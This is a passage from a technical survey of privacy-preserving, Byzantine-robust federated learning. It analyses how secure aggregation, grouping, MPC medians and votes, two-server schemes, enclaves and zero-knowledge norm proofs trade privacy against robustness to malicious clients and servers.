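Each secure sum on its own hides its members' values, but the server can combine the sums to compute (42 + 19 − 37)/2 = 12, which is the first client's value. It can find the other three values in the same way.

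SHARE creates this situation within a single round if the server regroups the same updates several times and averages the results. Regrouping gives honest clients another chance when they have shared a group with a malicious one. It also improved the results of Krum and the median in tests without attackers, where each client held only two of the ten image classes. Velicheti and colleagues used ten regroupings per round unless they state otherwise. With 60 clients in groups of three, the server then receives 200 sums involving 60 unknown updates. Four regroupings can be enough to solve the equations, and ten almost certainly are. Tests with these settings therefore measure robustness without any real privacy from the server. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that exposure becomes almost certain as the number of regroupings grows. They also report that a single grouping per round often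 works well.

With one grouping per round, the equations no longer match exactly, because clients' updates change between rounds. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies how much protection this gives when the server selects K of N clients at random each round and learns one sum. It proves that if the clients' models stay the same, and both K and N − K are at least a fixed share of N, the server can recover every model after N rounds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. Constant models are the worst case, but models are nearly constant towards the end of training, and a server can make them change less by sending out the same global model repeatedly.

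In a test with 40 clients, 8 of which took part in each round, So and colleagues waited until a digit classifier had nearly converged and then estimated the individual clients' models from the sums. The errors were very small, but this is weaker evidence of a privacy leak than it seems, because near convergence all the clients' models are close to the global one, and the private information is in the small differences.

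Groups make the problem worse because each group's sum gives the server another equation. With 1,000 clients and one sum per round, the server needs at least 1,000 rounds to determine every model. If all 1,000 clients are split into 100 new groups each round, 11 rounds can be enough.

### Fixed batches

As a remedy, So and colleagues propose permanently dividing the clients into batches of T. In any round, either the whole batch contributes to a sum or none of it does. With eight clients in four batches of two, a server that needs four participants can choose any two batches, which gives six possible combinations. The server can never separate the contributions of two clients in the same batch, however it combines the sums across rounds. Any selection scheme with this guarantee must have such a batch structure, as So and colleagues also prove.

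However, one absent client keeps its entire batch out of the round. So and colleagues tested this with 120 clients, 12 of whom were meant to take part in each round, and dropout rates from 10% to 50%. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Selection | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data | Handwritten digits, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.64% | 45.20% | 85.79% |
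| Random, least frequent participants first | 65.06% | 47.89% | 94.04% |
| Batches of 3 | 64.80% | 47.21% | 94.16% |
| Batches of 6 | 65.01% | 46.35% | 89.88% |
| Fixed groups of 12 | 55.70% | 37.74% | 75.26% |

Small batches lose almost nothing, while fully fixed groups score about 9 to 19 points below the better random method, mainly because of skipped rounds. If each client is absent 30% of the time, a complete group of 12 is available in only 13% of rounds. Two complete batches of six are available in 70% of rounds, and four complete batches of three in nearly all.

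A group could avoid skipped rounds by continuing without its missing members, but this would bring back the leak. If a group's sum covers clients 1, 2 and 3 in one round and only clients 1 and 2 in the next, the difference between the two sums approximates client 3's model.

### What fixed groups cost in robustness

The experiments by So and colleagues did not include malicious clients, so their figures show only how much batches hinder ordinary training. Under attack, fixed groups concentrate the damage on particular honest clients. With 1% malicious clients and groups of ten, an honest client shares its group with at least one malicious client 8.6% of the time. If the server draws new groups each round, every honest client loses its influence in about one round in twelve. With fixed groups, 8.6% of the honest clients can lose their influence throughout training, and the model may never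 learn what only their data contain.

Fixed groups are safer in one respect. In the earlier example with 25 clients in buckets of three, the five attackers held a majority of buckets in 36% of shuffles. Reshuffling every round would almost certainly give them a majority at some point, while a single fixed draw has a 64% chance of never doing so. The server can also follow a fixed group over time and notice if its average always leans the same way, which is harder with regrouping because the attackers' influence is spread over different groups.

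Velicheti and colleagues compared fixed groups with changing groups under attack, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the groups. They allowed ten regroupings per round, tuned the Zeno++ filter separately for each method, and gave the size of the fixed groups as three in one place and five in another.

A server could also keep small batches fixed and combine them differently in each round. If it paired batches of five at random into groups of ten, it could work out at most the sum of each batch. With 1% malicious clients, the expected share of contaminated groups would still be 9.6%, but only 3.9% of honest clients would permanently share a batch with a malicious client. This halves the number of clients that the robust rule can exclude in every round, but hides each client among five instead of ten.

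### Who draws the groups

In SHARE, the server assigns clients to groups. A malicious server could put one honest client in a group with nine accomplices, then subtract their updates from the group's sum to recover the honest client's update, even though the masks worked as intended. The privacy claims of both SHARE and HeteroSAg exclude this attack by assuming an honest-but-curious server. Liu and colleagues distinguish such a server from an actively malicious one, which may fake identities or send fraudulent messages.

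Neither protocol lets clients check how the server assigned them to groups. The threshold in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues offers partial protection, but small groups leave little margin. In a group of ten with a threshold of seven, the guarantee holds against a server colluding with up to three members, and the sum then covers at least four others. A server that chooses the members can easily include a fourth colluding client.

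Each client could instead compute the groups itself from a public list of registered clients. FLCert, the ensemble method of Cao and colleagues, assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, although its purpose is to limit malicious clients. To protect against the server, the hash should also include a public random number that nobody could predict when the clients registered. Otherwise the server could create accounts until enough of them landed in the victim's group. The server also must not be free to choose the participants after the random number is drawn, or it could leave out the honest members of a group.

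Even a fair draw fails to protect honest clients if the server controls enough accounts. If half of all participants are accomplices, the chance that the other nine members of an honest client's group of ten are all accomplices is 1 in 512. If the groups are redrawn in each of 500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once rises to about 62%, while with fixed groups it stays at 1 in 512. Verifying identities at registration is therefore necessary even if the server has no say in the draw.

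## Computing a vote or a median on hidden updates

A server that sees only group sums must discard a whole group to remove one malicious client. Alternatively, the parties can apply the robust rule to the individual updates while keeping them hidden, so that the server ideally learns only the result. The cryptography changes what each party learns and how much computation the rule takes, but not the result, so an attack that defeats the median on visible updates, such as "a little is enough", also defeats a hidden median.

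### Arithmetic on pieces of a secret

In Shamir's secret sharing, where a secret is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, parties can calculate with the pieces alone. Suppose three parties hold pieces of the secrets 3 and 4, each hidden in a straight line:

| Party z | Piece of 3, on 3 + 2z | Piece of 4, on 4 + z | Sum of pieces | Product of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
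| 2 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 63 |

The sums of the shares lie on the line 7 + 3z, so any two parties can recover 3 + 4 = 7. The parties can add the secrets without sending any messages. The products of the shares lie on the curve 12 + 11z + 2z², which gives the correct product, 3 × 4 = 12, at z = 0, but recovering it takes three parties. After another multiplication, three would no longer be enough.

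The parties therefore turn the curve back into a line after each multiplication. The crossing height is a fixed combination of the three products, 3 · 25 − 3 · 42 + 63 = 12. Each party splits its product into fresh pieces, sends one to each of the others, and applies the same combination to the pieces it receives. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a prime number.

Another method uses Beaver triples, which are hidden random numbers a, b and ab that the parties prepare in advance. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and compute pieces of

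xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a) · b + (y − b) · a + ab

from the pieces they already hold. Either way, additions are free and multiplications cost communication.

Summing updates requires no multiplications, whereas robust rules require many. The squared distance between two updates takes one multiplication per entry. Krum computes this distance for every pair of updates, so with 1,000 clients and a million-entry model it needs about 500 billion multiplications per round. The median needs comparisons, and a general method for comparing two hidden numbers has to process them bit by bit. Touat, Maouche and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, tried to compute the median with general-purpose circuits for sorting and comparing, and found this impractical.

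### Revealing the winner without the tally

A majority vote is easier, because the sum of the updates' signs is enough to compute it. Secure aggregation can provide that sum, but the server then learns the tally. If three clients vote and the total is 3, all three must have voted +1. When both signs are equally likely, all three clients agree on a quarter of the entries, and the server learns every client's vote on those entries. If it learned only that +1 had won, four of the eight combinations of votes would still be possible.

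To hide the tally, the clients have to apply a function to the hidden total that returns only the winner. Additions and multiplications are the only available operations, so the function must be a polynomial. For three voters, F(x) = 4x + 2x³ works modulo 5:

| Votes for +1 | Total x | x modulo 5 | 4x + 2x³ | Result modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 66 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 144 | 4, which equals −1 |
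| 0 | −3 | 2 | 24 | 4, which equals −1 |

Such a polynomial exists for any number of voters n and any prime p above n. By Fermat's little theorem, y^(p−1) equals 1 modulo p unless y is 0. The expression 1 − (x − m)^(p−1) is therefore 1 if the total x equals m, and 0 for every other possible total. F is the sum of this expression times the sign of m, over all possible totals m. With three voters and p = 5, the sum expands to 32x³ + 224x, which is 2x³ + 4x modulo 5.

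The polynomial's degree can reach p − 1, so a vote among 30 clients may need powers up to x³⁰. Hi-SAFE, a 2026 protocol by Joo, Hong, Lee and Shin, computes these powers with Beaver triples. According to *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026), Hi-SAFE assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and it cannot tolerate dropouts or wrong messages.

Their newer protocol, TierSecAgg, replaces the chain of multiplications with a single mask. Before the round, the clients prepare pieces of a random number a and of its powers. During the round they reveal only y = x − a, which is uniformly random. Since x = y + a,

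x³ = y³ + 3y² · a + 3y · a² + a³

and likewise for other powers. Everyone knows y, so each client can compute its piece of F(x) without further messages and send it to the server. For 30 voters and a model with 37,254 weights, Joo and colleagues measured 136 milliseconds of computation per round, compared with 735 for the Beaver-triple method. The number of successive exchanges fell from 31 to 2. They wrote both implementations themselves and left out the preparation in both cases.

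### Two levels of voting

TierSecAgg is designed for networks in which small devices report to local servers, which report to a central cloud. Each local server learns the winning vote in its own group of clients, multiplies it by the group's weight, and adds masks that cancel when the local servers' numbers are added together. It splits the masked number into pieces for all the local servers, which forward them to the cloud. The cloud recovers the masked numbers and adds them up.

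The cloud therefore still learns a tally, but of group results rather than individual clients' votes. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that with two groups of equal weight, a total of +2 reveals that +1 won in both.

The trust assumptions differ between the levels. A local server may try to learn its clients' votes, with help from fewer than half of them, but it must follow the protocol when computing the group's vote. In their dealings with the cloud, fewer than a quarter of the local servers may be malicious, so correcting the errors of one malicious server requires at least five local servers. The cloud must follow the protocol and not collude with the local servers. If it colludes with some of them, the protection covers only the others.

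Within a group of n clients, the server can still find the winner if e clients send wrong pieces and s drop out, provided that

2e + s ≤ n − 2t − 1

where t is the number of colluding clients that must not learn anything about the others' votes. A wrong piece counts twice because the server has to locate it as well as do without it. A group of six with t = 1 can cope with three dropouts, or with one dropout and one wrong piece. In tests on movement-sensor data, accuracy was 92.3% for every combination within the limit. When 2e + s rose from the permitted 3 to 4, 5 and 6, accuracy fell to 91%, 72% and 40%.

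Keeping the updates secret adds nearly as much traffic as voting saves. The table shows the calculated traffic per round for 30 clients in six groups and a model with 454,922 weights.

| Traffic | MB per round |
|---|---|
| Plain votes, one bit per entry | 1.7 |
| Secure votes | 51 |
| Ordinary updates, 32 bits per entry | 55 |
| Between the local servers and to the cloud | 23 |
| Preparation before the round | 495–1,154 |

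The preparation adds far more traffic than the vote itself, although it can run while the clients are training. The figures for the secure votes and their preparation use a modulus of 31. Groups of five need a modulus of only 7, which by the same formula would reduce the 495 MB to about 41 MB.

### A well-formed lie still counts

The error correction in TierSecAgg repairs pieces that do not lie on the same curve as the others. It does not stop a client from reversing its sign and sharing the false vote correctly, and that vote counts just as it would if the votes were public.

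A malicious client may be able to do more than that, since the protocol specifies no check that the shared number is +1 or −1. Suppose two honest clients both vote +1, and a malicious client shares the number 2. The total is 4, which equals −1 modulo 5, so F returns −1 and the malicious client outvotes the two honest ones. Sharing 2 also gives −1 if the honest clients disagree. The clients could prevent this by computing (v − 1)(v + 1) for each hidden vote v and revealing the result, which is 0 only for a valid vote. This would take one more multiplication per client and entry.

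The same gap exists one level up, where Joo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect a local server that reports a false winner. They calculate that such a server can shift the total by at most twice its group's weight, so the outcome changes only when the vote is close. But this limit assumes that the false report is still +1 or −1. The consistency check would also accept a larger number, because it tests only whether the pieces lie on one curve.

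In a test with ten local servers, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.1% when three servers reversed their reports. When three sent inconsistent pieces instead, accuracy was only 19%, because the protocol was set to tolerate two and aborted every round. A fallback that identifies and excludes those servers would avoid this, but the test did not use it.

### Finding a median by counting

Giskard, by Touat and colleagues, computes a coordinate-wise median without comparing any two clients' values. Each client compares its own value with a public number, the pivot, and answers 1 if the value is at or below it and 0 otherwise. The clients secret-share their answers, and the system reveals only the number of 1s. If more than half are 1, the median is at or below the pivot; otherwise, it is above. The next pivot is the midpoint of the remaining range.

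Suppose eight honest clients have the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients always answer 1. The search starts with the range −2 to 2.

| Pivot | Ones from honest clients | Total | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 3 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | 3 | 5 | 0.9375 to 1 |

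The search converges to 1.0. If the malicious clients always answer 0, it converges to 1.1. They can also give inconsistent answers that no real value would produce, but Touat and colleagues prove that the result in this example still lies between the fourth and sixth honest values, 1.0 and 1.1, up to the precision of the search.

The proof depends on each malicious client shifting a count by at most one. A client that submitted 1,000 as its hidden answer instead of 1 would decide every comparison alone. The parties that hold the pieces of each hidden answer b therefore compute b(1 − b) and reveal the result, which is 0 only if b is 0 or 1. If the result is not 0, they replace the answer with 0.

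Ten steps narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. In tests with handwritten digits, six steps or fewer left accuracy at the level of guessing, while ten were enough under every attack tested. Touat and colleagues also compared the method with other robust rules on visible updates, using 100 clients, 25 of them malicious. Accuracy was within 0.4 points on handwritten digits and within 2.7 points on CIFAR-10. This test is just outside the proven guarantee, which requires that fewer than a quarter of clients be malicious.

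The counts leak some information. In the example, the total rises from 2 to 3 between the pivots 0.75 and 0.875, so everyone learns that exactly one client's value lies between them, though not whose. With a million clients this reveals little about any one of them, but in a consortium of ten it may be enough to recognise an unusual member.

### What Giskard costs

Giskard has no central server. Each client sends the pieces of its answer to a randomly drawn committee of clients, which adds up the answers it receives. The committees form a tree and pass their hidden counts upwards. Only the top committee reveals a number. Fewer than a quarter of each committee's members may be malicious, so that they cannot pass on a false count.

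The tree spreads the work among clients, which reduces communication for the busiest client but increases the total over all clients. With a million clients, 5% of them malicious, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest client would have 3.5 GB of communication with the tree, compared with 6.2 TB if a single committee did all the counting.

These figures are for the median of a single model weight. With 10% malicious clients, the busiest client's traffic is 8.5 GB for 1,000 clients and 77 GB for a million. With 20% malicious clients and a million clients in total, it reaches 870 TB, because committees must be much larger to keep the malicious share of each reliably below a quarter. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so for a million-weight model trained by 1,000 clients, 10% of them malicious, the busiest client's traffic would be about 8.5 PB per round.

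*GISKARD* describes experiments with up to a million participants, but nobody ran the protocol at that size. Touat and colleagues measured the traffic of its building blocks in a prototype and multiplied it by the number of times each would run. They estimate that one median would take minutes to hours with 10% malicious clients, assuming every client has a 1 gigabit per second connection. The protocol scales better than earlier designs, but its constant factors are still far too large for training a neural network.

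### Distances, and what they reveal

Rules that choose or weight whole updates avoid comparing every entry. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed a two-server design of this kind in 2020. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it, and sends one to each server. The servers use Beaver triples to compute the distances between all pairs of updates. One server learns these distances and decides which updates to keep, as Krum would. The other learns only the sum of the kept updates.

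BREA, by So, Güler and Avestimehr (2021), needs only one server because the clients hold secret shares of each other's updates. They use these to compute shares of the pairwise distances between updates. The server reconstructs the distances and selects updates with a rule similar to Krum. Touat and colleagues point out that each client's computation and communication grow with the square of the number of clients.

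In both designs a server sees every pairwise distance. These show which clients have similar data, for instance which two hospitals send updates unlike everyone else's. A server with accomplices among the clients can learn more. For any update u and any vector v,

2 · (u · v) = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²

Suppose one accomplice submits a vector of zeros, and another submits a vector v that is 1 in a single entry and 0 elsewhere. For every other client's update u, the server learns the distances to these two vectors, ‖u‖ and ‖u − v‖, and can use them to compute the exact value of that entry in u. Each further accomplice exposes another entry. The exposed entries are a small part of a large model, but Pasquini and colleagues needed only two weights to detect whether a client's data contained a chosen image.

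### Compressing updates first

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, compare each client's update with a reference gradient instead of with other clients' updates. One of their two servers, which screens the updates, computes the reference from a small trusted data set it holds. An update gets more weight the better its direction matches the reference, and none if it points the opposite way. The scheme also scales all updates to the same length.

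Each client adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to the aggregation server. The screening server can generate the same mask from a shared seed. If the update is (3, 4) and the mask is (10, 20), the aggregation server holds (13, 24). The inner product of this masked update with the reference (1, 1) is 13 + 24 = 37. The screening server computes the mask's inner product with the reference, 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracts it from 37 to get 7, the inner product of the true update with the reference.

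The update's length is harder to compute. Its square equals

‖13, 24‖² + ‖10, 20‖² − 2 · (13 · 10 + 24 · 20) = 745 + 500 − 1,220 = 25

and the last term multiplies numbers that only one server knows by numbers that only the other knows. The screening server therefore sends its mask in encrypted form, and the aggregation server computes the term without decrypting it. This takes a slow cryptographic operation for every entry.

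Qin and colleagues reduce the number of entries with a random projection, which replaces the long vector by k random combinations of its entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the squared length changes by at most a fraction ε, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is here the chance of failure), if

k ≥ (4 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε²

For an error of 10% and a failure probability of 1%, about 1,320 numbers are enough for each compressed vector, whether the model has a million weights or a billion. The servers use the compressed vectors only to measure length. They aggregate the full updates, so compression does not make the model less precise.

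Compression made the computation 25 to 35 times faster and cut communication by a factor of 17 compared with the same scheme uncompressed. Qin and colleagues report that the defence worked with up to 40% malicious clients. The defence requires clean reference data, as Zeno++ did in the tests of small groups. The projection must also stay secret from the clients, because anyone who knew it could construct a huge update that the projection shrinks to almost nothing.

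The screening server learns each update's approximate length and its similarity to the reference. The aggregation server learns how much weight each client received, and so which clients the scheme rejected.

Qin and colleagues criticise shortcuts in earlier two-server schemes. One lets clients report the length of their own updates, which a malicious client can falsify. Others check only similarity or only inner products. Two schemes add the same random number to every entry of an update, so a server can compute all the differences between entries.

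### Servers that must not collude

Two-server schemes assume that the servers do not share what they know, and they provide no privacy if the servers do. In the scheme by Qin and colleagues, if the screening server handed over just the seeds, the aggregation server could unmask every client's update, including those it had stored from earlier rounds, without the clients noticing.

The other designs spread the pieces more widely, and the number of parties that would have to collude differs accordingly:

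| Design | Who could jointly uncover a client's contribution |
|---|---|
| He, Karimireddy and Jaggi; Qin and colleagues | The two servers |
| BREA | More clients than its chosen secrecy threshold |
| TierSecAgg | t + 1 clients in the same group, where t is below half the group |
| Giskard | About a quarter of the committee that holds the client's answers |

Whether it is reasonable to trust two servers depends on who runs them. Two departments of one company offer little protection, as do a company and a contractor that it pays and can replace. Two organisations with separate owners and a legal duty to their own users offer more, but they may still rent computers from the same cloud provider, run the same faulty software or receive orders from the same court. If each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that both are breached that year is 1 in 10,000. If they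 share a provider with a 0.5% chance of a breach that exposes both, that risk alone is 50 times as large.

Joo and colleagues consider the assumption most plausible where separate organisations run the local servers and the cloud. A consortium of hospitals could meet it by having two members or an outside regulator operate the servers. A phone company would have to find a partner with a reason to refuse its requests. The scheme by Qin and colleagues also requires clients to trust both servers to follow the protocol, because it assumes the servers are curious but otherwise honest. A dishonest screening server could choose a reference with a single non-zero entry and read that entry in every update.

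### Trusting a sealed processor instead

The second organisation can be replaced with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor. CrowdGuard relies on one. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The client checks the signature and that the fingerprint matches the published program, then encrypts its update so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

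Inside the enclave, the updates are ordinary numbers, so the program can run a median, Krum or nearest-neighbour mixing at close to normal speed and release only the new model. Nobody outside has to learn distances, counts or similarity scores, and the rule doesn't need a special polynomial. In these respects, an enclave is better than any of the protocols above.

The clients have to trust the manufacturer, the program and the processor's resistance to attack. An operator who cannot read the memory may still observe how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses or which addresses it accesses. For example, if the program fetches only the update that Krum has selected, the operator may be able to tell from the addresses whose update it was. Programmers can prevent this by making the program access every update in the same order, which makes it somewhat slower.

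Breaking an enclave defeats its protection as completely as collusion defeats a two-server protocol, but the enclave's operator needs no partner to do it. A flaw in a processor design also affects every machine that uses it, although the manufacturer may be able to fix it with an update. Two organisations could each run half of a two-server protocol in an enclave, using processors from different manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves, but the servers would again have to do all the work of computing on hidden values.

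## Norm bounds, and proofs that a hidden update respects them

Computing a median on hidden updates is expensive because the rule compares clients with one another. A norm bound needs no comparison. The server sets an upper limit B on the length of an update, shortens every longer update to that length, and takes a plain average:

u ← u · min(1, B/‖u‖)

In the first example of a corrupted average, nine honest clients sent values between 0.8 and 1.2, and the tenth sent −59, which brought the average to −5. With B = 1.2, clipping changes −59 to −1.2, and the average becomes (9 − 1.2)/10 = 0.78. Centred clipping limits each value's distance from the previous round's result instead of from zero.

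### How far bounded clients can push

Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart. A malicious client that replaces an honest update can therefore change the average of n updates by at most 2B/n, and f such clients can change it by at most

2fB/n

With n = 1,000, f = 10 and B = 1, this is 0.02 per round, which is small compared with an honest update of length 1 but can be nearly as large as the average of the honest updates. Near the end of training, honest updates point in mostly random directions, and the average of 1,000 independent vectors of length 1 is only about 0.03 long. The attackers can also push in the same direction every round, as they can with the median's small errors.

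How far the push accumulates depends on how it affects the honest clients' loss. If it raises their loss, the model stops moving once each of the 990 honest clients pulls back by about 0.01, which cancels ten clients pushing by 1. If it doesn't affect their loss, they don't pull back, and the ten clients move the model by 0.01 per round. Over 500 rounds this adds up to 5, which is five times the longest update the server accepts.

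The median's error, by contrast, depends on how much the honest updates differ. If they are all identical, the median returns exactly that vector, while the clipped average can still move by 0.02. If they have length 1 but little in common, their standard deviation is close to 1, and the median's proven bound allows an error of about 2, a hundred times clipping's limit. Clipping compares well when attackers are rare and honest clients differ. With 30% malicious clients, clipping's limit rises to 0.6B.

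Clipping also shortens honest updates that exceed B. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) found that a low limit slowed training and a high one let attacks through. A fixed limit also becomes looser as the model converges, because honest updates get shorter. *RoFL* therefore sets B to 1.5 times the median of the update lengths that clients report. As long as most clients are honest, false reports can't move the median outside the range of the honest ones.

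### Committing to an update and proving its length

Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates, so it can't clip them. Each client has to clip its own update to a norm bound and prove that the result is within it. RoFL uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for this.

A commitment fixes a hidden value so that the client can't change it later. To commit to a number w, the client picks a random r and publishes g^w · h^r, where g and h are public elements of a group like the one used in Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The r hides w. To open the commitment to a different number, the client would need to know which power of g equals h, which nobody knows.

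A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden value has a stated property and reveals nothing else about it. In one of the simplest, a client proves that it knows the x behind a public value g^x:

1. It picks a random k and publishes g^k.
2. It receives a random challenge c.
3. It answers with z = k + cx, and the verifier checks that g^z = g^k · (g^x)^c.

With x = 3, k = 10 and c = 4, the answer is 22, and both sides of the check equal g²². The random k hides x, and a client that didn't know x could not answer an unpredictable challenge. In practice, the client computes the challenge by hashing its earlier messages, so nobody has to send one.

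RoFL makes the commitment itself the masked input, so the client can't prove something about one vector and submit another. A round has five steps:

1. The client rounds its update to small whole numbers. For each entry w, it sends g^w · h^r and g^r, where r is its mask from the secure aggregation protocol.
2. It proves that the committed entries respect the bound and that both values contain the same r.
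3. The server checks the proofs and discards the input of any client whose proof fails.
4. The clients help the server recover the sum of the masks, as in ordinary secure aggregation. The server compares this sum with the product of the g^r values.
5. The server multiplies the commitments together, removes the masks and reads off the total.

Suppose two clients hold 3 and 4, with masks 5 and 6. Their commitments multiply to g⁷ · h¹¹. The server learns the total mask, 11, and confirms it by checking that g⁵ · g⁶ = g¹¹. It then divides by h¹¹ to get g⁷ and tries small powers of g until it finds the exponent 7. Finding an exponent is normally infeasible, but this total is small enough to search for.

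RoFL can limit either the largest entry of an update or its Euclidean length. For the largest entry, the client proves that every entry lies in the permitted range. For a Euclidean length bound of B, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than B². The range check is still necessary because the arithmetic is modular, so the square of a large entry can wrap around to a small number. Modulo 101, for example, the square of 45 is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5. Since 5 is less than 3², an entry of 45 would seem to respect a bound of 3.

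### What the proofs cost in RoFL

For a model with 262,000 weights, each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update, to prove a bound on the update's Euclidean length. Proving a bound on its largest entry took 51 MB, or 48 times the size. Creating either proof took about two and a half minutes on a large cloud machine and eight to nine minutes on a small one. The server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client, so 1,000 clients would take the same machine more than five hours.

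RoFL can combine the range proofs into one proof of about 46 group elements, or 1.5 KB, so they make up very little of the upload. Most of the upload is the commitments, at least one for every weight, and the proofs that the commitments are well formed.

Lycklama and colleagues reduce the computation for the largest-entry bound by checking a random sample of entries, which the server picks after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the entries break the bound, about 3,700 checks have a one in 100 million chance of missing them all, whatever the size of the model. Sampling cut the client's proof time from 154 seconds to 9. But a client that breaks the bound in a single entry out of 262,000 has only a 1.4% chance of being caught. Lycklama and colleagues think a successful attack on so few entries would need to be extremely sophisticated. That is plausible for a backdoor,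 but a single huge entry may be enough to damage the model generally.

Sampling doesn't work for the Euclidean length, because one unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around. RoFL instead has clients train in a random lower-dimensional space, so each update has fewer entries. With 48 clients and an image classifier of 273,000 weights, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Time per round | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
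|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 s | 86% |
| Euclidean bound, full update | 2,250 s (estimated) | 85% |
| Euclidean bound, compressed update | 208 s | 82% |
| Largest-entry bound, sampled checks | 131 s | 85% |

### Can one client stop the round?

The server can tell which client sent a failed norm proof. But in RoFL it can detect inconsistent masks only in the total, so it has to abandon the round and try again with other clients. An attacker that takes part in every round could keep forcing the server to restart.

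In EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury et al., 2022), each client splits its update into pieces and shares them among all the other clients, who check the update together. They can verify any condition on the update, not just its length, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) is inconsistent about whether a malicious client can prevent EIFFeL from producing a result. It lists EIFFeL as robust in its comparison table but says in its discussion that EIFFeL may abort.

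The two versions of ACORN, by Bell and colleagues (2023), prove the same bounds as RoFL. ACORN-detect has much smaller proofs but also aborts when it detects cheating. ACORN-robust finds and removes the cheaters through a series of disputes. Ma and colleagues calculate that with 500 to 2,000 clients, of whom 1% to 10% are malicious, ACORN-robust finishes within 9 to 13 rounds of communication in 90% of cases.

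Armadillo needs three rounds. Its clients encrypt their updates with a method that stretches a short secret key s over a long vector x:

y = A·s + e + Δ·x (mod q)

Here A is a public matrix, e is a small random error that makes the key hard to find, and Δ is a scaling factor that keeps the error from disturbing the result. As a one-entry example, take q = 1,000, A = 123 and Δ = 100. A client with input 3, key 7 and error 2 computes 861 + 2 + 300 = 1,163 and sends the remainder modulo 1,000, which is 163. A client with input 4, key 5 and error −1 computes 1,014 and sends 14. The server adds these to get 177. If it learns that the keys add up to 12, it subtracts 123 · 12 = 1,476 and gets 701 modulo 1,000. The nearest multiple of 100 is 700, so the total is 7.

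The server therefore needs only the sum of the short keys. Each client splits its key into pieces and sends them to a committee of 512 other clients, whose members add up the pieces they receive. If a client sends a piece that doesn't match its commitment, the committee member can prove this to the server, which removes the client. Members can't produce such a proof against an honest client, so false accusations fail. Error correction recovers the correct total when some members report wrong sums. As long as malicious members and dropouts stay within set limits, a malicious client can influence the result only by choosing its input within the permitted bound.

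Armadillo's proof of the Euclidean bound uses a theorem of Lagrange, that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. A client with update x finds whole numbers a₁ to a₄ such that

B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

and proves this equation without revealing any of the numbers. For x = (3, 4) and B = 6, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11, which is 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². If x were longer than B, the difference would be negative, and no squares could add up to it. A second proof shows that the numbers are too small to wrap around.

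One commitment now covers a whole vector, so the commitments and proofs take about 43 KB. For an update with roughly 16,000 entries, each client sends 660 KB in total, about ten times the size of the update in ordinary 32-bit numbers. Client computation takes 15 seconds, and each additional client adds 15 milliseconds of server computation.

In simulations with 1,000 clients, an Armadillo round took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. Most of the difference is time spent waiting for slow clients. If a protocol can lose 10% of its clients in total, it can lose only about 1% in each of nine rounds, so the server has to wait longer each time. The comparison relies partly on estimates, because ACORN-robust was published without an implementation.

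Ma and colleagues tested Armadillo only on small models, with each entry of an update limited to the 13 integers from −6 to 6. At the same rate per entry, a client with a million weights would need about 15 minutes of computation. Armadillo also assumes that the server follows the protocol, because a dishonest server could provoke complaints that expose an honest client's key. RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy against a dishonest server, but Ma and colleagues object that neither proves this formally. The usual proof method changes a hidden random value after the fact, which conflicts with a commitment that nobody can change.

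Two other single-server systems reduce the burden on clients but may have to abort. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each client sends one message per sum and can prove that its input is valid. In *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), committees of users compute gradients on secret-shared data and check conditions such as a norm bound. The paper reports that one training step on handwritten digits, with protection against malicious users, takes less than 0.7 seconds of computation per user. NOMAI also hides the model's weights from the users.

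### Checking with two servers

Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, avoids much of the overhead by using servers that don't collude. The client splits its input and a proof between the servers, which use their pieces to check the input together without either seeing it. The original version protects privacy only if the servers follow the protocol. Elsa, a 2023 successor, protects the inputs even if one server is malicious, but when a check fails, the honest server can't tell whether the client or the other server cheated.

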